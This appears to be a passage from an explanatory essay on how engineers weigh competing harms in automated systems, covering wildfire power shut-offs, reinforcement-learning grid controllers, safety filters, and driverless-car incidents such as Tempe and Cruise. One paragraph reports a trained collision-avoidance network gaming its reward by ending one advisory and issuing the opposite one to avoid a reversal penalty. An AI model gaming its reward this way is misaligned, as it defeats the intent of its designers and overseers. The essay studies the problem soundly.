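| Fire risk | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Load | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The poor area loses power first if the index multiplies fire risk, because the model then gives more weight to protecting that area from fire, but the rich area loses power first if the index multiplies load. If the index multiplies both, it cancels out and the weighting has no effect.

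The main argument for adding weights to the cost function is that losing the same amount of power harms some households more than others. A household that can afford a generator or a hotel loses much less from an outage than one that can't. Without explicit weights, the cost function counts every megawatt equally, which gives more weight to a large house with air conditioning than to a small flat.

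Some of the objections to weights are practical. An index describes the average resident of an area, so it misses a ventilator user in a rich area. Giving that person a battery helps them directly, without cutting anyone else's power or exposing others to more fire risk. Weights also don't prevent repeated shutoffs, because the line with the lowest weighted value will still be shut off every time.

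Operators could instead rotate outages among customers, or limit how many hours any customer goes without power each year, but this can disconnect more load overall. In the three-line example, turning off either the first or the second line removes 10 units of risk. Always choosing the second disconnects 5 MW, while alternating between them disconnects an average of 12.5 MW, more than twice as much. Many people would still prefer some sharing, especially if the tenth outage of a season does more harm than the first, but the formula has no term for that.

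### When the weight has no agreed owner

A preset weighting of fire against outages is inadequate when the two harms fall on different people and nobody has agreed who should set it. On the British grid, customers who lost power in 2019 also benefited, because a national blackout would have reached them too. In a wildfire shut-off, the people who lose power often aren't the ones being protected. For example, a transmission line can cross one town's forest to supply another town. If the operator turns it off, the second town loses power to protect the first from fire. Better forecasts and faster solvers would give more accurate estimates of what each town stands to lose, but wouldn't settle how much one should give up for the other.

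Rhodes and colleagues leave the choice to the grid operator, which has its own interests. Utilities in California may have to pay for fires that their equipment starts, even if they weren't negligent, while an outage costs them little beyond lost sales. In the two-day shut-off example, those sales might be worth $1 million. A company that weighed only its own losses would turn the line off once the chance of a $10 billion fire exceeded 1 in 10,000. Counting the harm to customers raises that threshold to 1 in 230 or 1 in 60. The generator owner who disconnects too readily has the same incentive, but here the outage is deliberate.

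The obvious alternative is for the regulator to decide how to weigh outages against fire risk. The CPUC has authorised shut-offs and requires reports on them, but reviewing a shut-off afterwards is a weak substitute for settling that trade-off beforehand. A public decision could at least state how much outage is worth accepting to avoid a given risk of fire, and limit how often the same customers lose power. People on both sides could then debate the trade-off before high winds arrive.

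Burying power lines largely removes the conflict between preventing fires and avoiding outages. *Evaluating Undergrounding Decisions for Wildfire Ignition Risk Mitigation across Multiple Hazards* (Piansky, Molzahn and colleagues, 2025) cites a simulated plan for Texas in which spending $1 billion on burying lines cut the load lost in shut-offs by more than 70%. But PG&E expects to have buried only about 1,600 miles by the end of 2026, compared with the 44,000 miles under fast-trip settings, and all customers pay for the work through their bills. LAist reports that when Southern California Edison, another large utility, asked to raise its rates, it wanted to bury more lines, while groups concerned about bills preferred insulated wires and fast-trip technology. These cost less but leave some customers with more outages.

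## Learned controllers and the safety filters around them

In most of the systems described so far, people wrote either the rule that turns a measurement into an action or a model from which a computer could calculate that rule. Engineers who train a controller by reinforcement learning instead write a reward, a score for each step. A program then tries actions in a simulator and adjusts a neural network until its average score is high. The weight given to each harm depends partly on the reward and partly on the situations the simulator produces.

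Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, set out a typical reward for running a simulated power grid in five-minute steps:

reward = a × survival + b × spare capacity on the lines + c × economic cost,

where the cost is zero or negative. Suppose that paying power stations to change their output would raise the capacity score from 0.2 to 0.3, at a cost of 0.05. If b and c are equal, the controller gains 0.05 by paying. If c is three times as large, it loses 0.05, and training will steer it towards leaving the lines fuller.

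This reward includes no separate penalty for a blackout. A blackout ends the simulated month, so the controller loses whatever reward it would have earned in the time left. It loses nearly the whole month's reward if the blackout comes on the second day and almost none if it comes in the last hour, even though customers would suffer equally.

A controller can also earn a good reward without behaving as its designers intended. Cone, Owen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System*, trained a network to do the job of the ACAS X tables. They penalised it for a near-collision, an alert, a reversal and the ending of an alert. Without the last penalty, the network could avoid the penalty for a reversal by ending a climb advisory and issuing a descend advisory a moment later. An earlier network had performed worse than the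 tables, partly because its developers had not set the penalties well. Like the designers of ACAS X, Cone and colleagues therefore chose the behaviour they wanted first, setting target rates for near-collisions, alerts and reversals. They then had a program search for penalties that would produce those rates.

The choice of training encounters can also affect how often the network alerts. In these simulated encounters, the two aircraft would come dangerously close about 40% of the time if the network did nothing, far more often than in real traffic. Dangerous encounters need to be somewhat overrepresented, because otherwise the network would see very few of them. But when the inputs don't clearly show whether there is danger, the network's estimate depends on how often danger followed in training, so it may alert too readily in ordinary flight.

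Engineers can look up any entry in a table, but a neural network produces an answer for every possible input, including combinations that never came up in training, and nobody has specified what those answers should be. The main attraction of a network is that it is smaller than a table. Cone and colleagues point out that a single table covering both vertical and horizontal manoeuvres would need terabytes of storage, so engineers have had to split the problem into two tables.

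### Penalties, limits and averages

Designers can discourage a harm by subtracting a penalty from the reward, or they can limit it:

- With a penalty, training looks for the highest value of expected reward − λ × expected harm.
- With a constraint, it looks for the highest expected reward for which expected harm ≤ d.

Suppose a controller saves £500 for each minute it runs a power line above its rating. With a penalty of £400 a minute, it will overload the line whenever it can, and with a penalty of £600 it never will. With a limit of one minute a month instead of a penalty, it will use the full minute. If the saving rises to £700 and engineers retrain the controller, it will overload the line whenever it can under the £600 penalty, but still for only one minute a month under the limit.

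Penalizing harm and setting a limit on it are closely related in practice. Many training programs turn the designers' limit into a penalty. They find the size of the penalty by raising it while the simulated harm is above the limit and lowering it while the harm is below.

A limit on expected harm restricts only the average, so it permits rare severe breaches. Over 1,000 months, one controller might overload a line for a minute every month. Another might cause no overload for 999 months and then overload the line for 1,000 minutes, nearly 17 hours, in the last. Both average one minute a month, but the second could destroy the line. A penalty per minute of overload doesn't distinguish them either. One remedy is to limit the average overload in the worst 1% of months, which is one minute for the first controller and 100 for the second.

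Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that rules which hold at every moment describe grid safety better than limits on total harm, but such limits are often easier to fit into existing training methods. Their measure of harm also records only whether each step is safe, not how unsafe it is. In their tests, the constrained controllers ran the grid poorly and still failed to meet the safety thresholds.

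### Two kinds of safety filter

Neither a penalty nor a limit on the average guarantees that any particular command is safe, so engineers can put a safety filter between the learned controller and the machine.

One kind of safety filter switches from the learned controller to a simpler one. Before each command takes effect, a monitor checks whether the simple controller could still bring the machine to a safe state afterwards. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately. The F-16's ground-avoidance system tests its escape path in much the same way. With this design, engineers need to verify only the monitor and the simple controller, however complicated the learned one is.

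Suppose a driverless warehouse truck must stay at least 5 m from a worker who is standing still. The truck is 9 m away and moving at 4 metres per second (m/s), and its learned controller requests the same speed. The simple controller can brake at 2 m/s², so the truck needs 4² ÷ (2 × 2) = 4 m to stop. It is exactly 4 m from the 5 m limit, so the filter has to brake fully now. A metre earlier, the filter would still have let the truck continue at 4 m/s.

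The other kind, a control barrier function, changes the command as little as possible. It starts from a safety margin h, here the distance minus 5 m, and limits how fast that margin may shrink. At each moment the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

choose the speed u with the lowest (u − requested speed)²,

subject to: rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h, and u within the truck's limits.

Driving towards the worker at speed u shrinks the margin h at the rate u, so the condition becomes u ≤ γ × h. With a gain γ of 0.5 per second and a margin of 9 − 5 = 4 m, the highest permitted speed is 0.5 × 4 = 2 m/s. The filter therefore reduces the requested 4 m/s to 2 m/s, but would leave a request for 1.5 m/s unchanged. With a margin of 2 m the truck may drive at 1 m/s, and with a margin of zero it must stand still.

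This calculation assumes that the truck can change speed instantly. It can't, so the filter must start acting further away. At 4 m/s it begins to act when the margin is 8 m, and keeping to the falling speed limit from there takes braking of at most γ × speed = 0.5 × 4 = 2 m/s², which the brakes can just deliver. A gain of 2 per second would delay intervention until the margin was 2 m, but would then require braking of 8 m/s². Choosing the gain therefore also sets a trade-off in advance, since a lower gain interferes more with harmless driving and a higher one requires stronger brakes.

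A filter also gives little protection if it fails at the same time as the controller it guards. Donnelly, Abuhmida and Tubb (2022), in *The drift of industrial control systems to pseudo security*, argue that a plant's safety system should share no power supply, cabling, sensors, logic or memory with its ordinary controller. Ordinary software on a shared computer can lock up the processor or overwrite the memory that the safety software needs. They were warning about products that combine the two systems, which manufacturers increasingly promote. The warning applies at least as strongly to a filter that runs on the same computer as a neural network.

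### A barrier function for a diving aircraft

The command that a filter checks can also come from a person. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, designed one for a simulated F-16. It stays as close as possible to the pilot's command to raise or lower the nose, subject to

vertical acceleration + k₂ × climb rate + k₁ × (height above ground − 100 m) ≥ 0.

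The climb rate is negative in a dive, so a fast descent can require an upward pull while there is still height to spare. The designers worked out the gains k₁ and k₂ beforehand for different speeds, bank angles and nose angles, using a cost function that favours a late, hard pull. A second filter weakens the pull if it would stall or overstress the aircraft.

In 850 simulated dives, the system avoided the ground 849 times (99.88%). In the one failure, the aircraft started at 1,121 metres, flying at 330 m/s with its nose 65 degrees down. A 9 g pull-up from that dive uses about 770 metres, by the height-loss formula given earlier. That left a little over a second to roll the wings level and build up the pull, and the aircraft hit the ground despite pulling 9 g for about six seconds.

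Altunkaya and Özkol also report no nuisance activations. They call an intervention nuisance-free if the pull is as hard as the aircraft allows and the lowest point comes close to the 100-metre buffer. On average, the lowest point was 100 metres. But all 850 runs began with the aircraft nose-down, so they provide little evidence of whether the system would stay inactive in ordinary low flying, where many needless activations would presumably occur.

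The ground in these runs was also flat and at a known height, so errors in the map or the aircraft's position could not cause a failure. The filter relies on a standard model of the aircraft's aerodynamics, and its designers accept that the filter could perform worse if the real aircraft differed greatly from the model. They have not yet flown the system. The result is good evidence that the mathematics works when the model is accurate.

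### Learned control of power grids

Grid operators can often relieve an overloaded line cheaply by changing how lines connect inside a substation, which reroutes the power. Choosing the right change is difficult because there are so many options. A substation with two generators, one load and four lines has 55 possible rearrangements, and a large one can have more than 65,000. This has made the problem popular with reinforcement learning researchers, most of whom use Grid2Op, a simulator from the French grid operator RTE.

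A learned controller has to compete with a simple search that simulates each available action one step ahead and picks the best. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own tests on a 14-substation grid, the search completed every test period, while a standard learned controller survived 87% of the time steps on average. When the simulator also disconnected lines without warning, as a storm might, the search completed no test period and survived 9% of the steps. Because it looks only one step ahead, the search does not account for the benefit of keeping capacity in reserve.

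The search is also slow on larger grids. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, trained a network to predict how heavily loaded the worst line would be after each action. Their controller intervenes only when some line is already close to its limit, and then chooses among the actions with the lowest predicted loading:

| Grid | Method | Average reward | Milliseconds per step |
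|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | Standard learned controller | 106,856 | 0.009 |
| 14 substations | One-step search | 127,823 | 0.190 |
| 14 substations | Dogoulis and Cordy | 127,823 | 0.032 |
| 36 substations | Standard learned controller | 120,541 | 4.1 |
| 36 substations | One-step search | 158,549 | 184 |
| 36 substations | Dogoulis and Cordy | 149,963 | 0.9 |

On a 118-substation grid, the learned method earned up to 255% more reward than the standard learned controller. It was also about 2.5 times as fast as a specialised program that engineers had built for that grid, but the specialised program controlled the grid better. The learned method's clearest advantage is therefore speed, which matters less when a decision is due every five minutes than it would in an emergency.

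None of this guarantees that a chosen action is safe. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports that a learned method occasionally proposed an arrangement that the grid could not operate in, so its designers added a procedure that backtracks until it finds a workable one. Designers can also remove dangerous options beforehand. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), the controller can't choose any arrangement that connects a generator or a customer through a single line, because a fault on that line would cut it off.

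Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a filter that simulates each command one step ahead and vetoes it if any line would exceed its limit. In the stress test, the simulator disconnected a line on a small grid. The table adds results for a larger grid without that disturbance; each run lasted up to 200 steps:

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak line load (limit = 1) | Vetoes |
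|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, line lost | Learned, no filter | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid, line lost | Learned, with filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid, line lost | Two-level learned, with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Learned, no filter | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid | Two-level learned, with filter | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The filter helped the basic controller survive three times as long, but the load still peaked 14% above the limit the filter was meant to enforce. The paper's appendix suggests that this happened because the controller could only disconnect a line or do nothing, and the filter replaced every vetoed command with doing nothing. If losing one line has already overloaded the others, doing nothing leaves the overload in place.

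On the large grid, the controller did about as well without the filter. Malik concludes that safety should come from the architecture and not from the reward, which may be right, but this result is weak support for it. The stress-test results are averages over 20 runs and the large-grid results over only five, and the paper still contains placeholder figures.

### What operators use, and the rules they face

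All of these experiments took place in simulators. Marchesini and colleagues, some of whom work for the French, British and German grid operators, wrote in 2025 that people still change the grid's layout by hand, guided by what has worked before. Malik describes the use of learned controllers in real power systems as still limited in 2026.

Control rooms use machine learning mostly to make predictions. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, lists typical uses such as spotting faulty equipment, scheduling maintenance and advising operators. Some modern local controllers run small trained models for tasks such as balancing loads, and suppliers are building in models that predict grid frequency.

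Under these voluntary principles, owners should first consider whether an established technology would do the job. They should also limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and set thresholds at which the plant reverts to conventional automation or manual control. Large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they are unreliable and can invent information.

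Human approval suits decisions that can wait a few minutes, such as reconfiguring a substation, but it can't work for load shedding, where relays must act within a fraction of a second. CISA recognises that problems with active AI control can escalate before operators notice them, and warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to take over. In practice, the guidance suggests keeping conventional relays for the fastest functions.

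Technical standards for AI in safety functions are still being developed. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. In 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, on AI and functional safety. It sorts uses of AI by how much they can affect a safety function, and AI techniques by whether existing safety standards can cover them. One of its suggestions is a supervising function, equivalent to a safety filter, that keeps the AI within safe limits. The report contains no binding requirements, and the two bodies have been drafting a specification, TS 22440, to provide some.

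The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and make it suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. Organisations that use the system must keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it.

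These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. It isn't obvious which grid controllers they will cover. The Act's definition of a safety component includes components whose failure endangers people, but its preamble describes safety components as ones that protect infrastructure without being necessary for it to function. A learned filter that guards against overloads would probably qualify, but it's less clear whether a learned controller that runs the grid day to day would. None of the duties specifies how much of one harm a designer should accept to avoid another.

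### Where the filter's protection ends

The filter's guarantee depends on its model of the machine. Suppose oil on the warehouse floor reduces the truck's braking from 2 m/s² to 0.5 m/s². The filter still begins to slow the truck 8 m before the limit, but stopping from 4 m/s now takes 16 m. The truck crosses the 5 m limit at 2.8 m/s and hits the worker at 1.7 m/s, although the filter solved its optimisation correctly at every step. If designers assumed the worst floor from the start, the gain would have to be 0.125 per second, and the truck would have to begin slowing 32 m before the limit on every trip. Measuring the grip would avoid most of the delay this causes.

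Sometimes no safe command exists, as in the 65-degree dive. The filter then needs a fallback, and designers must decide which limit to give up first. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) describes a controller that simulates its ten best actions with all lines working and again with single lines failed, then picks the one with the lowest worst-case load. If every action would overload a line after some failure, the controller drops the failure test and considers only the present load. This is sensible because preventing an actual overload matters more than preparing for a possible one. But it removes the precaution when the grid is weakest, so operators should know when the test has been dropped.

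A safety filter does not guard against harms that its measured variables don't represent. The truck's filter measures only the distance ahead, so it can brake hard enough to throw the load onto someone standing beside the truck. Malik's filter checks only that the lines are not too heavily loaded, so it would accept a command that left them nearly empty. Lightly loaded lines contributed to the Spanish blackout of April 2025 by raising the grid's voltage.

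## Automated driving, where situations cannot be listed in advance

The warehouse truck had one worker to avoid and could always stop. A car on a public street has to deal with cyclists, children, lorries and fire engines, and no single measurement captures the danger the way frequency does on a power grid. Stopping isn't always safe, because another vehicle may hit a car that stops in a motorway lane, and a car that stops in a junction may block an ambulance.

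Designers limit the problem with two concepts defined in document J3016 from the standards body SAE International. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day. A robotaxi's domain might be the streets of one city in any weather except snow. The minimal risk condition, the car's equivalent of a safe state, is a stable, stopped state that the vehicle enters when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip. A driverless car must reach it without help, for example by stopping in its lane or pulling over.

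An operational design domain lists the conditions in which an automated car is designed to drive, but danger on a street often comes from events. Designers can exclude snow from the domain, but not a person stepping out from between parked cars. A car can therefore be inside its operational design domain and still meet a situation outside its design scope.

### Emergency braking and needless stops

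Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted. A person is still driving and the system has only one action, so it works much like a safety trip in a chemical plant.

In May 2024 NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, required automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. According to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), NHTSA's reply to objections from manufacturers, the system must work at 6 to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and at 6 to 45 mph for a pedestrian. In track tests at up to 62 mph, the car must brake in time to avoid touching the vehicle or dummy in front.

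Two more tests check for needless braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. The system may add only slight braking in either test.

Avoiding all contact is harder at high speed because the system must start braking earlier. A car moving at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v² ÷ 2a to stop, so it must begin braking v ÷ 2a seconds before it would reach the obstacle. With hard braking of 8 m/s², that is about 0.8 seconds at 30 mph and 1.7 seconds at 62 mph. Steering 2 metres to one side takes about 0.9 seconds at either speed, if the tyres can accelerate the car sideways at 5 m/s². The system can therefore wait at 30 mph until the driver has almost no chance of steering clear, but at 62 mph it must brake while the driver may still be about to change lanes, so some of that braking will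 be needless.

Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 6 mph in the tests. By the same formula, this would let a car travelling at 62 mph brake only about 0.02 seconds later, so it would probably prevent little needless braking. NHTSA refused, estimating that the change would lead to one more death, three more serious injuries and 2,192 more minor injuries a year among pedestrians.

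NHTSA's defence of the rule as a whole is weaker on needless braking. It had too little data to estimate how often the new systems would brake needlessly, so it assumed the same rate as in existing cars. It argued that benefits of 17 to 21 times the costs left plenty of room for error. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, reports the regulator's estimates of a $354 million annual cost and a net benefit of at least $5.8 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes. Extra needless braking would have to do at least that much harm to cancel the net benefit. This is a good argument for having a rule, but it doesn't show that the highest test speeds are worth the needless stops they may cause.

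NHTSA also concedes that nobody can anticipate every situation that might fool a braking system, and it relies on investigations and recalls to deal with those its two tests miss. In 2023, for example, it opened an investigation into Freightliner trucks. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, drivers made 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road, and some trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane.

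The rule's future is uncertain. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that the carmakers' association sued in January 2025 and that the court put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the rule. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reports that current cars still have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light, and asks for data on needless braking. The current deadline stands unless the agency adopts the proposal. Safety groups oppose the delay, and one quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) calls it unnecessary and dangerous.

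### Tempe: a one-second delay to limit false alarms

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber's software was driving, with a human operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the sequence in its 2019 report:

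| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | Software's response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Detects an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alarm and begins to slow gently |

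The software never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside marked crossings. Each time it changed her classification, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

The one-second delay was a deliberate trade-off. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. In terms of the threshold rule, Uber gave heavy weight to the harm of needless braking and relied on the operator to limit the harm from missed dangers. But the software did not account for the operator looking at her phone, and it did not sound an alarm until the delay had ended.

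A second preset rule made the delay worse. If maximum braking could no longer prevent the collision, the car would only slow gently and sound the alarm. The rule did not account for how much less harm a slower impact does. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² from when it first detected the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to around 20 mph, depending on how quickly the brakes responded.

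Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of the encounter with that system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. Uber later removed the one-second delay, let the software brake hard even when braking could not prevent a crash, and kept Volvo's braking system on.

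### San Francisco, October 2023: pulling over with a person underneath

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and its owner, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. According to their report, published in January 2024, the taxi moved again because its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. After a collision, the software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over, depending on the type of collision detected. One camera captured the woman's legs, but the software did not track them.

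Pulling over is a reasonable rule after a minor bump, because a stopped car blocks traffic and other drivers may run into it. City officials had also complained for months about driverless cars blocking buses and fire engines. In this case, however, the driving system had not recognized that a person was under the car. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would have investigated before driving on.

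Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a collision like this one. Its recall notice estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would on average take between 500 days and nearly 14 years to encounter one such collision.

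### San Francisco, December 2025: everyone asks for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 electricity customers and that Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's explanation differs from a photo caption in that report, which describes one taxi as unable to detect traffic lights. According to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm that its choice is safe. The power cut produced so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and some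 cars waited in the road for an answer.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from Waymo. The company's post doesn't include the number of requests, the wait times or the number of stalled cars, so outsiders can't tell how much of the disruption the backlog caused. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that the cars had a rule for dark signals, but they don't show how often it failed.

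A cautious rule can stop working as more cars use it. Suppose ten staff each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If the fleet sends five requests a minute, few cars wait for long. If a power cut raises this to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait ten minutes.

Waymo's confirmation rules set a fixed trade-off between a short delay and the risk of a wrong decision at a junction. The delay does little harm when one car requests a few seconds of help. It does much more harm when hundreds of cars request help at once, and each car had no information that so many others were doing so. Waymo says it chose the rules out of caution during its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

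Waymo paused its service during the power cut and sent cars back to their depots in waves. It has since begun giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it presumably raises slightly the risk that a car will misjudge a junction without a person checking.

### Sharing out risk along the way

In all three cases the question was whether to stop, wait or move. A driverless car also constantly makes smaller choices, such as how much room to leave when it overtakes a cyclist. Moving away from the cyclist may bring the car closer to an oncoming lorry, so its position determines how the risk is split between the cyclist and its own passenger.

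Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp, of the Technical University of Munich, built a planner that makes this division explicit. They described it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. The planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and estimates each person's risk on each path:

risk = probability of a collision × severity of the likely injury.

It estimates severity from accident data, using factors such as the speed and angle of the impact and whether the person has a vehicle around them. It then adds up weighted costs for three things:

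- the total risk to everyone
- the differences between people's risks
- the harm to whoever would be worst off

The planner also gives less weight to a risk that another road user creates by breaking the rules, and it sets a maximum acceptable risk, which a path may exceed only if no better path exists.

Invented numbers for the overtaking car show what the costs do. The units are chances in ten million of a serious injury, and the largest individual risk represents the worst-off person:

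| Position | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total | Difference | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the cyclist | 1 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| In between | 4 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Near the lorry | 9 | 2 | 11 | 7 | 9 |

A planner that minimised only total risk, or only the risk to its passenger, would drive near the cyclist. If all three terms count equally, the scores are 21, 15 and 27, so the planner chooses the middle position. This adds one unit of total risk but divides the risk more evenly. Staying behind the cyclist might be safer than any of these positions, so a planner also needs a term for making progress, or it might never overtake.

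Geisslinger and his colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios and compared it with planners that lacked these ethical terms, including one that considered only its own occupants. As expected, their planner put less risk on other road users than the occupant-only planner did. The results support the claim that the planner can follow its weights in varied traffic. They are much weaker evidence that it would reduce injuries, because the simulated risks depend on the same kind of collision and injury estimates that the planner uses to make its choices.

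Later in 2023 Geisslinger and other colleagues published a follow-up that makes the maximum acceptable risk the main criterion for choosing a path. The university has developed a research car, EDGAR, for testing planning software on real roads, but the published evidence for the ethical weighting still seems to come mainly from simulation. Whoever deploys such a planner must also choose the weights, which the simulations can't determine.

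### Are trolley problems a useful test?

Most public debate about the ethics of driverless cars has instead concerned trolley problems, in which someone must choose which people a runaway vehicle will kill. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967. The Moral Machine experiment collected nearly 40 million responses to such choices online. Participants generally preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and younger people over older ones. Some of the researchers later proposed using these responses to automate a car's decisions.

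In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) argues that moral dilemmas can't serve as a benchmark for ethical behaviour. A benchmark needs a correct answer to score the machine against, but philosophers use dilemmas partly because the answer is disputed. A car that matches the survey matches average opinion, which may be wrong. Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving already rejects one of the survey's preferences, since it forbids cars to weigh human lives by personal characteristics, which would include age.

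The three accidents and failures described here also suggest a practical objection to trolley problems, since none of them required a choice between victims. In Tempe, braking earlier would have helped Herzberg without sacrificing anyone else, and a car with a perfect score on trolley problems could still have failed to recognise her. Trolley problems also specify who is present and what each action will do, which are the facts that Uber's and Cruise's software got wrong.

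Supporters of risk-based planning reply that forced choices between deaths may be rare, but every path through traffic distributes some risk, as in the overtaking example. This is a good reason to study how harm is distributed, but it does not justify using trolley problems as a benchmark, because a choice between certain deaths reveals little about how to compare small risks. A better test would measure how much risk a planner puts on each group over many ordinary trips and compare the results with publicly agreed limits. If those limits came only from a survey, LaCroix's objection would still apply, and someone would have to defend them on other grounds.

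### When stopping makes things worse

A fixed weighing of harms and benefits fails when a car meets a situation its designers didn't specify, and no list can include every situation. Adding Cruise's accident to the list helps only with similar accidents. Designers can cover more situations by making the car respond to effects that many causes share, as grid relays do. A car could slow down for anything moving towards its path, however it classifies the object, and stay stopped after a collision until it has accounted for everyone who was nearby. Both rules would cause more needless stops, so they make sense only if stopping is reasonably safe.

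The minimal risk condition can still be dangerous, because the risk depends on where the car stops and what is around it. Pulling over was dangerous for the woman under the Cruise taxi, but staying still can be dangerous in fast traffic. Always choosing the same option will sometimes be wrong, and choosing case by case requires reliable information about the surroundings.

A stop that is safe for one car can be harmful when a whole fleet makes it. Cars with the same software tend to react to the same event in the same way, much as the small British generators did when they disconnected together in 2019. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, some robotaxis blocked others during the San Francisco power cut, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car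 as independent. An operator could limit how many cars wait in one area, or stop sending cars there once the queue for help starts growing.

An earthquake would be a harder test because it could cut power, block roads and disable the mobile network at the same time. Cars could lose contact with remote staff just when they most needed their help. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who thinks regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake properly. That proof would have to cover the fleet and its remote staff as well as the individual car.

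## Should such systems reason about harm themselves?

Nobody can list everything a driverless car may meet on a street. Some philosophers and engineers conclude that machines in this position should evaluate harm for themselves. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, made an early case for this, which has roughly four steps:

1. Systems that operate on their own in many settings will meet situations their designers did not foresee.
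2. To limit harm in such a situation, a system must take account of the harmful consequences its actions could have, and choose accordingly.
3. Traditional product safety doesn't give a system that ability.
4. These systems therefore need some capacity for moral decision-making.

They support the first step by describing how engineers work. Hundreds of people in separate companies and teams contribute to one machine, so there may be nobody who fully understands how the finished system will respond to new inputs. For the third, they compare complex machines with toasters. A toaster that catches fire isn't morally to blame, and neither is a complex machine that unknowingly does harm, but people still get hurt.

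### Acting as if moral

Allen and colleagues want machines to act as if they were moral agents, and they set aside whether a machine could really be one. They disagree among themselves about whether a suitably programmed computer could have a mind.

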